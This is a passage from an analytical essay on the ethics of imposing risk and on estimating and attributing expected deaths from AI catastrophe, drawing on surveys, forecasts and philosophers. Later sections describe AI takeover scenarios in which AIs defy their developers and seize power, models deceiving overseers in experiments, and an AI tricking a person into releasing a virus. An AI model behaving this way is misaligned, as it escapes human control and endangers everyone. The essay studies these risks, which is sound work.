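According to a reviewer for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek's *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) tries to identify what people lose when a risk causes them neither injury nor fear. Oberdiek thinks a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrian she nearly hit, because she interfered with the pedestrian's autonomy. He argues that imposing a risk narrows people's options, much as laying traps in a field takes safe paths away from anyone who might cross it, even if nobody steps on a trap.

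The reviewer was not persuaded by Oberdiek's explanation. If someone fires a one-bullet revolver at an unsuspecting man eating dinner and the chamber is empty, the man has the same options as before. Another commentator compared a gun that will kill a woman only if she stays in her chair with a device that will kill her if she moves. The device removes far more of her options, but if she intends to stay, using the gun is the more serious wrong. These are good objections to Oberdiek's explanation, but both commentators accept that imposing a risk can be wrong in itself.

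The sleeper's case suggests a simpler explanation. She lost no options, since she would have slept until morning anyway, but she had a right not to have the man gamble with her life. In his entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something overrides that right.

A wrong does not seem to need an injured victim. Suppose a camera recorded the man, and the sleeper, who woke up unharmed, watches the film the next day. She would surely be right to think that he had wronged her, and it would be odd if watching the film had created the wrong. The lack of injury matters more for compensation, which courts rarely award for risk alone.

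### Risks that everyone accepts

A better objection is that an absolute right against risk would forbid driving and nearly everything else. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates nobody's rights. He saw that no cut-off would be convincing, because people who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

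Suppose the revolver had a million chambers instead of six. Most people would still condemn the man, but they wouldn't condemn a driver who imposed the same one-in-a-million risk on the sleeper while taking a child to school. The man with the revolver offers the sleeper nothing, but the driver has a decent reason for his trip, and the sleeper is free to drive past his house too. Hansson builds on this kind of exchange and suggests that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

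Everyday risks therefore show that people need a justification for imposing a risk, and that they often have one. It is fair to hold a developer to account for a risk even if it harms nobody, and the developer can reasonably respond by pointing to the benefits and to whoever agreed to the risk.

### Risking everyone's life

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

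Häggström concludes that Altman's duty of restraint was even stronger than the taxi driver's. The driver knows the odds, risks four lives and asks his passengers first, whereas Altman had no reliable estimate of the odds, was potentially risking 8 billion lives, and had asked few or none of those people. Häggström is right about the missing consent. But his conclusion also depends on how the benefits compare with the risk, and, as he acknowledges, a product that helps many millions of people is worth far more than five minutes.

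The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a real example of this kind of gamble. Häggström describes how physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the risk and judged ignition very unlikely, but in their report they still called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

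Whether the physicists gambled with everyone's life depends on what counts as a risk. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for judging acts by their objective risk rather than the risk suggested by someone's evidence. If the objective chance of ignition was zero, the physicists exposed nobody to risk. By the same reasoning, a developer would bear no responsibility for releasing a model it feared might be deadly if the model was in fact harmless. That seems too lenient. The bullet in the revolver also had a definite position once the cylinder stopped, and the man is no less guilty for that. Expected harm uses the probability given the available evidence, because that is the only probability anyone can act on beforehand.

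The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he hopes AI will save people from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own limit, but he judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages and finds that far too high. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk at 2% over 35 releases would mean limiting the risk from each to about 1 in 1,700.

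### Whether small risks add up

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't condemn a release on that basis alone, because decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Some philosophers also object to adding different people's risks together at all.

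Many of these philosophers are contractualists, who hold that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each individual (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). They compare people's complaints one at a time, so they think doctors who can either save Ann's life or cure any number of other people's headaches must save Ann.

Contractualists disagree about how strong someone's complaint is when she faces only a risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which bases complaints on each person's prospects before the act. On this view, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would. On the ex post view, we consider how things will turn out and who will then have the strongest complaint.

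Rüger describes Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one leg permanently paralysed. Another would have a 99.9% chance of protecting each child completely and would otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. On the ex post view, doctors must choose the paralysing vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the paralysing one. The doctors can then tell every family that they did what was best for their child.

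Rüger replies that this view attaches too much importance to ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the strong ones, disfiguring their occupants and reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save the person in the weak box. If the boxes are opaque, however, nobody knows who is in which, and each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Rüger rightly finds it hard to accept that the ex ante view now favors killing one person, when all that has changed is what people can see.

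The victims of a future AI catastrophe are equally hard to identify in advance. On the ex ante view, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives each person only a very weak complaint. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country runs about the same risk of dying every half day, based on the death rates used in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

The ex post view doesn't by itself restore the total of 8,000, because contractualists who hold it still have to decide how much an unlikely complaint counts. In the vaccine case, each child's luck was independent of the others', so some deaths were practically certain. Extinction would kill everyone or no one, so there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will have a complaint.

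An analyst can avoid taking sides by reporting both the risk to each person, one in a million, and the expected total, 8,000 deaths. A government planning for its whole population needs the total. A developer would have to justify the individual risk to each person.

### Consent and shared benefit

Frick's riskier vaccine is acceptable largely because the children who bear the risk also stand to benefit. This is rarely true of everyone a developer puts at risk. Someone who relies on a model at work gets some benefit in return for the risk, but a farmer who never uses one bears the same risk of extinction and may get nothing. On Hansson's principle, the risk to the farmer is acceptable only if the wider exchange of risks and benefits works to his advantage too. Helping to bring him cheaper medicine, for instance, would strengthen the developer's case, but the developer's own profits would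 not.

Requiring everyone's permission would give each of 8 billion people a veto. Hansson thinks such vetoes would produce a society of stalemates, but he also thinks, according to Häggström, that anything less than a veto doesn't deserve to be called informed consent. Häggström would settle for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. More recently, in *Full speed ahead!*, he asked for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

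Majority consent is still weaker than individual consent. The man with the revolver would be no less guilty if the sleeper's neighbours had voted to let him in. But governments impose many ordinary risks by majority decision, for example when they build roads. A vote on AI would at least make the public partly responsible for the risk, which a few companies now impose on their own authority.

Some philosophers instead ask what people would agree to if they didn't know what position they would have in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected well-being, which again requires adding up well-being across people. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Philosophers who use this test can therefore still disagree about whether to add up well-being.

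### Deaths, money and control

Bressler and Heal recommended counting climate deaths before converting them to money, and the same advice holds for AI. But a count of deaths misses one of the main AI scenarios. Häggström fears an AI that takes control of the world from humans and possibly kills everyone. If it took control without killing anyone, the count would be zero, even though humanity would have lost the power to decide its own future. Measuring the harm in money has the same problem, because an economy run by machines might grow.

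An estimate is clearer if it lists loss of control separately, with a probability and no death toll, so that readers can decide how much it matters. An analyst could convert loss of control into an equivalent number of deaths, but that number would be pure judgement and might dominate the total.

### People who would have lived

Someone born in 2030 and killed by an AI system in 2040 is a victim in the ordinary sense. Carbon studies already count such people, since many of those Bressler expects warming to kill late this century have not been born yet. It is much harder to decide whether to count people who will never exist because a catastrophe killed everyone who might have been their ancestors.

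Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Without and with these people, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}000 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 10^{16} \times 10^{-6} = 10\ \text{billion}$$

Counting future people multiplies the figure by 1.25 million. By comparison, if two analysts disagreed a thousandfold about the probability of extinction and a hundredfold about a developer's share of it, their results would differ by a factor of only 100,000. Even if extinction were certain, fewer than 10 billion people now alive would die.

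Those who would count future people argue that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, since survivors could rebuild. Opponents argue that people who never exist lose nothing and have no complaint. Estimates of how many future people there could be are also easy to inflate. Häggström notes that Bostrom's larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or live as computer software. Under some of these, even a risk of 1 in 10^30 has an expected toll in the trillions. Häggström suspects that his chance of starting a global catastrophe is higher than that whenever he crosses a street.

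Häggström has a lot of sympathy for the idea that future people matter, but he now considers relying on it an impractical detour, because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. Attribution should also focus on people alive today, because adding future people to the total makes every other input irrelevant. Future people belong on a separate line, with a label other than "deaths".

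### Whether later deaths count for less

A discount rate gives a harm less weight the later it happens. Economists discount money partly because money invested today grows. Bostrom considers a different reason, pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it happens later. He treats 3% a year as a medium rate.

Discounting can cancel the effect of counting future people. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people were born every year for a billion years, which makes 10^16 people. At 3% a year, they would count for as much as

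$$10^{7} \times \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1.03^{t}} = \frac{10^{7}}{0.03} \approx 333\ \text{million}$$

people today. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then cost 333 future lives instead of 10 billion. Even a rate of 0.1% would reduce the number to 10,000, about the same as the expected deaths among people now alive.

Pure time preference is hard to defend for deaths. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in a hundred years counts for about a twentieth of a death today, though it will be no less bad for the person who dies. Uncertainty about whether later people will exist is a much better reason to give them less weight, but it should be included in the probability estimates, where readers can see and dispute it.

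### The lives lost to delay

The calculations so far count only the harm AI might cause, but Bostrom's working paper considers what people would lose without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might find ways to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

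His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 97\%$$

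This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a threshold of 33%.

Bostrom's later models also allow for waiting, with the danger falling as safety research advances. In these models, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and the best delay is typically still less than ten years if the risk is higher. A more detailed version assumes that safety research advances fastest just after researchers get the finished system to study. It is then often best to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

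Bostrom doesn't offer this as a policy recommendation. He warns that badly designed pauses could backfire and that his models are incomplete. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that choosing the best timeline would require considering other important factors, and that he set aside an analysis of extinction risk from an impersonal perspective, which would include future generations.

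Applied to one company, the argument could make its net harm negative. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer brings superintelligence forward by 30 days and that all deaths from other causes then stop at once. The developer has saved 170,000 × 30, or 5.1 million, lives. If it also adds a probability *p* of extinction, its net expected harm is

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times p - 5.1 \times 10^{6}$$

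which is below zero whenever *p* is less than about 1 in 1,600.

These assumptions are generous to the developer. New medicines take years to reach most patients, and the benefits arrive only if the launch goes well. A developer that excuses its risk by saying rivals would build the same system anyway must also give up most of the credit for the 30 days. The result also depends on counting only people alive now. Including 10^16 future people lowers the threshold to about 1 in 2 billion. Bostrom's earlier work, from 2003, showed that when future people are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

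Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it says nothing about consent and mostly ignores what people want apart from their own well-being. He expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95% or even 1%.

Bostrom makes some allowance for caution. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and one of his models gives extra years less value the longer a life already is. This lengthens the best delays only somewhat. Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer because it undermines the comparison with surgery. A heart patient decides about his own operation, but launching superintelligence would put 8 billion people at risk, many of them healthy, without asking most of them.

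### Gross or net harm

Saving some people's lives doesn't justify killing others. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients can't offset killing one against them. Anyone who believes that people have a right to life will therefore want to see a developer's gross figure, which counts the harm without subtracting the benefits. But this principle has limits. About 1,000 more children would die with Frick's riskier vaccine than with the paralysing one, because the riskier vaccine sometimes fails, yet it may still be the right choice because it improves every child's prospects.

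Launching superintelligence would have the same justification if it were best for each person. But Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, because the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy do. Suppose again that superintelligence adds 20 years of life. For someone with 10 years left, launching increases expected years of life at any risk below 67%. For someone with 60 years left, the risk must be below 25%. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore benefit the older person and harm the younger one, so nobody could justify it to both of them as being in their interest.

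Benefits can therefore offset a risk to the same person much more easily than a risk to someone else. An injured person seeking compensation needs the gross figure, and so does an insurer, who must pay claims regardless of how many people the product helped. A government deciding whether to allow or delay a technology needs the net figure, because a ban can also cause deaths. It also needs a breakdown of who would gain and who would lose. An engineer deciding whether to join a developer may reasonably want both figures, since she may care about the overall effect of her work and about the risks she would help impose on people.

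Anyone who publishes a net figure should also give the gross figure, and should subtract only the benefits of the conduct that creates the risk. A developer can't fairly offset the danger of today's model with a cancer cure it hopes to get from a later one unless it also counts the later model's danger.

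## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is and how many it would kill

To estimate expected deaths, an analyst needs the probability of each catastrophe and the number of people it would kill. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so some analysts ask informed people to estimate it. The answers usually concern AI as a whole and are of little use for estimating the risk from any one company. Analysts can also describe the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. This can show how a particular model changes the risk, but only in the scenarios they thought to describe.

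### Asking researchers for one number

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

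In the survey's general question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The previous round, in 2023, had a median of 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in that round ran from 0% to 70%.

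The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

The question behind these figures covers both human extinction and a future in which billions of people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. Multiplying the answer by 8 billion therefore overstates the expected deaths. Journalists often report the figures as the chance that AI kills everyone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that, after the 2023 round, headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

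The question also doesn't specify a period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a probability of extinction is uninformative without one, and a 10% chance by 2035 is a different forecast from a 10% chance over the next thousand years. The question also doesn't specify what to assume about government action. A researcher might give a low answer because she thinks AI is safe, or because she thinks it is so dangerous that governments will step in.

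Researchers' answers can also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The same researchers' answers about extinction are probably not much more stable.

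Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a slightly changed version of the question at a public event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, just as AI Impacts' respondents had chosen to reply. AI Impacts' sample also probably includes too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on.

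Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what seriously worries them, and concludes that the existential threat does not. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or unemployment that she regards as certain.

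AI models can't provide a useful independent estimate. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their training text probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their answers seem to reproduce an average of human estimates, with far less variation than the human estimates have.

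Individual estimates have the same defects as the surveys, and they often concern different events:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.
- Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives more than 10% for human extinction within ten years, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.
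- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% for extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are guesses, but an analyst who leaves the probability out in effect sets it at zero, which is probably a worse guess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and she is right that nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions.

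### Forecasting particular events

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoids some of these problems. Its 272 experts forecast a fixed period, the five years to late 2030, under two stated scenarios, one in which companies and governments add no new precautions against AI risks and one in which they take practical and cost-effective ones. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own in two further rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method.

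The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new precautions (95% interval) | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
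| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The experts disagreed a great deal about catastrophic outcomes, but the intervals show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion.

The 21% is the chance of any catastrophe, whether it causes a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to such things as democracy or privacy. A wave of fraud that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count.

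The probabilities can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both of the first two rows, and a single event could cause several of the outcomes. The middle column sums to 90%, which is far too high for the chance of at least one catastrophe, a probability the study didn't measure. The general formula for expected harm requires scenarios that don't overlap, so an analyst could use one of these rows in it but not the whole table.

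The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and specialists may have chosen their subject because it alarmed them. According to the study, domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on earlier forecasting questions.

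The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a standing panel called LEAP. Its survey of May and June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these probabilities for such a catastrophe caused by AI:

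| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are much easier to use than AI Impacts' 10%, because each has a date, a minimum death toll and an assumption about the pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, a 10% chance of at least 800 million deaths makes the expected number of deaths by 2100 at least 80 million. If progress is slow, the expected number is at least 16 million. Both figures are minimums because the forecasts cover any catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and one could kill far more.

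The difference between the two rows only partly reflects the harm done by rapid progress. The experts were imagining two different worlds, and a world with much better AI in 2030 might also have different wars, laws and economies.

A single overall probability also requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, so it doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 23% chance, any more than expecting 23% of voters to choose a candidate gives her a 23% chance of winning. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute originally reported the figure as a plain probability and changed the wording after readers objected.

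LEAP also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by late 2030, even though its threshold in deaths was 20,000 times higher than the other panel's. Some of this difference may come from the Delphi study's inclusion of intangible harms, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. An estimate based on only one of these panels would therefore depend heavily on who was invited to join it.

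Some surveys record opinions about acceptable risk or policy instead of probability estimates. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. These opinions can't be used to calculate expected harm, though a legislator may care more about them than about any probability.

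### Building an estimate from attacks

When the danger is that someone will misuse a model, an analyst can start from the attack itself. Expected deaths per year are

$$N \times a \times s \times h$$

where *N* is the number of people or groups capable of trying, *a* is how many attempts each makes in a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average number of deaths if it does. The analyst estimates all four with and without the model. The difference between the two results is the model's marginal risk.

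In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, experts made a similar comparison. They put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at about 0.3%. They estimated that the chance would rise to 1.5% if AI models matched expert virologists, and would fall back to about 0.4% with safeguards. If each epidemic killed at least 100,000 people, the models would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and at least 100 with them. The safeguards included checks on orders for synthetic DNA as well as protections on the models, so developers couldn't claim all the credit for the reduction.

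Figures like these are useful to a court or regulator because they concern a decision a developer might face, such as whether to release a capable model without safeguards. But a total of 1.5% doesn't show how the models would make an epidemic more likely. The inputs below are invented, and the last two columns show two ways of getting from 0.3% to 1.5%.

| | Without the model | Model improves attacks | Model also attracts attackers |
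|---|---|---|---|
| Groups capable of trying | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In both cases the model adds 2,400 expected deaths a year, but the best precautions differ. If the model mainly helps existing attackers succeed, the developer should concentrate on blocking detailed laboratory advice. If it also attracts new attackers, checking who its users are becomes more valuable. In the last column, the total rises fivefold even though no single factor more than doubles.

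SaferAI, a French non-profit, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It broke each attack into steps and used a model's score on hacking tests to estimate how the model would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage. It then simulated the total damage many times, drawing different values for the uncertain inputs.

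Some of SaferAI's estimates came from human experts and some from language models acting as experts. Kauk found that AI researchers' answers to the extinction question varied five times as much as language models' answers did, so using simulated experts could make a very uncertain estimate look precise.

Cybercrime suits this approach because past losses are on record. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In 2031, people will be able to check only the forecast for whichever scenario is closer to what happened.

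There is no such record for engineered pandemics, so the estimate depends on judgements about each step. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of designing a suitable virus, a 10% chance of then growing it, and a 10% chance of then spreading it, the chance of success is 0.5%. An AI model that made the design step certain to succeed would only double this, while one that raised the chance of growing the virus to 50% would multiply it by five.

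Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making such a virus was like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If he is right, a high score on written biology questions is weak evidence that a model is dangerous unless it can also help with practical work.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves out any danger the analyst didn't think of. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, imagines a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Nobody in his scenario intends to attack, so a calculation that starts by counting attackers would give it a probability of zero. The surveys don't have this problem, because a researcher who answers 10% can include dangers she couldn't describe in detail.

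Multiplying averages can also mislead. If a model persuades unskilled people to attempt an attack, the number of attackers goes up but their average chance of success may go down. An analyst should therefore estimate the risk from skilled and unskilled attackers separately and add the results.

### How many people would die

A loss of control could kill everyone or nobody, so its expected harm depends on how many people it would kill as well as how likely it is. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt estimates the death toll from a takeover, in which AIs defy their developers' intentions and seize effectively all power. He expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls his notes "low-effort" and very speculative, but they explain the reasoning behind his estimates.

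The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate concerns what the AIs would do once they were in charge. They might build industry across the whole planet and kill people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. He thinks that sparing people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Even a slight concern for human life might therefore be enough for them to spare people.

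He puts the chance that the AIs have at least this slight concern at 85%, and the chance that even then it isn't enough to save most people at 20%, perhaps because rival AIs can't coordinate. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight concern saves most people from industrial expansion. After allowing for AIs that care much more or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15%.

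Two other causes add to this. Killing people might help the AIs to win or keep power, to which he gives a 5% chance of causing extinction. They might also want people dead for its own sake, which he thinks unlikely and gives 4%. Together these come to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

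He defines death broadly, to include changing someone's mind so drastically, without informed consent, that they effectively become a different person. He counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

One commenter objected that a billionth of the AIs' resources could still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for saving people might rather keep the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant enough to give up that billionth, and that people show this kind of concern all the time. Hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepted that humans behave this way but doubted that AIs trained by trial and error would.

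Greenblatt's estimate depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If AIs weigh human survival against everything else they could do with the same resources, they won't spare people just because doing so takes few resources, and the chance of extinction is much higher than 25%.

Another reason to expect more deaths is that people would fight back if they saw an AI destroying the conditions they needed to live. They might stop it early, with few deaths and no takeover. But once an AI had beaten their armies and cut off their power, medicine and food, it could probably kill everyone who was left. On this view, takeovers that kill about half of humanity are rare, and someone who thought most takeovers would end in extinction might reasonably expect a takeover to kill nearly 90% of people.

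This view has a gap, because destroying civilisation wouldn't necessarily cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that a process capable of devastating the world's institutions would need another way to kill all the survivors. An AI with full control might have one, but a failed takeover or an engineered pandemic might leave some people alive.

Expected harm rises in proportion to deaths, so the expected harm attributed to a developer would be 3.6 times higher if a takeover killed 90% of people than if it killed 25%. Greenblatt thinks this difference shouldn't change anyone's actions much, which is fair for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, since both outcomes would be terrible. The probability of a takeover is probably a larger source of disagreement than the death toll. LEAP's forecasts for 2030, which concern a broader kind of catastrophe, differ more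 than twelvefold between slow and rapid progress.

The number of people an epidemic kills can matter as much as its probability. An epidemic that just met the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold would kill 100,000 people, but another might kill 100 million. Suppose that 99 in 100 such epidemics killed 200,000 people and the other killed 100 million. The average would be about 1.2 million deaths, so an analyst who assumed the typical 200,000 would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of six.

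### Why an industry's risk is not a developer's

The AI Impacts and LEAP forecasts cover AI from every source. LEAP's forecast of 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid includes the danger from companies not yet founded and from AI that governments build for themselves. Multiplying it by a developer's current market share would make no sense, because the number of users measures danger no better than computing power does.

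To attribute risk to a developer, an analyst needs to forecast the chance of catastrophe both if the developer releases its model and if it doesn't. AI Impacts, the Delphi study and LEAP didn't collect these forecasts. LEAP's comparison between slow and rapid progress is the closest, but it concerns the speed of the whole field.

Suppose, for illustration, that rapid progress alone explains the rise in the forecast for 2030 from 0.08% to 1%, and that one developer is responsible for a tenth of the acceleration. That developer would have added 0.092 percentage points to the risk, or at least 736,000 expected deaths. This result depends directly on the one-tenth share, which is made up for this example, and the panel provides no evidence for it.

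Developers are well placed to make the missing forecasts because they know the most about their own models. Their risk reports contain many measurements, such as scores on biology and hacking tests, or how often a model deceives its overseers in an experiment. Most of these help to estimate the chance of success in the attack formula, but they help much less in estimating how many people would attack, how often they would try, or how many people they would kill.

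Developers usually state their overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in words. For example, in a February 2026 report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. A reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. For an outcome that would kill 8 billion people, the first probability gives 8 million expected deaths and the second gives 800.

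A developer that releases a model presumably believes the risk is below some level, and it could publish that level. If it said the chance of its model causing human extinction was at most 1 in 100,000, for instance, it would be accepting responsibility for up to 80,000 expected deaths, and outsiders could ask what evidence supported the limit. The developer has a decent reason not to publish an exact probability, because it doesn't know one and critics would quote the number as if it did.

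## Dividing a shared risk among developers and others

Most forecasts of catastrophe concern AI as a whole, so an analyst who wants a figure for one developer has to decide how much of the total to attribute to that developer. There are several reasonable rules for doing this, and for the same company and danger, the share can be zero under one rule and a third of the total risk under another.

### Four rules and three developers

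Suppose that companies A, B and C are the only frontier developers. All the probabilities here are invented.

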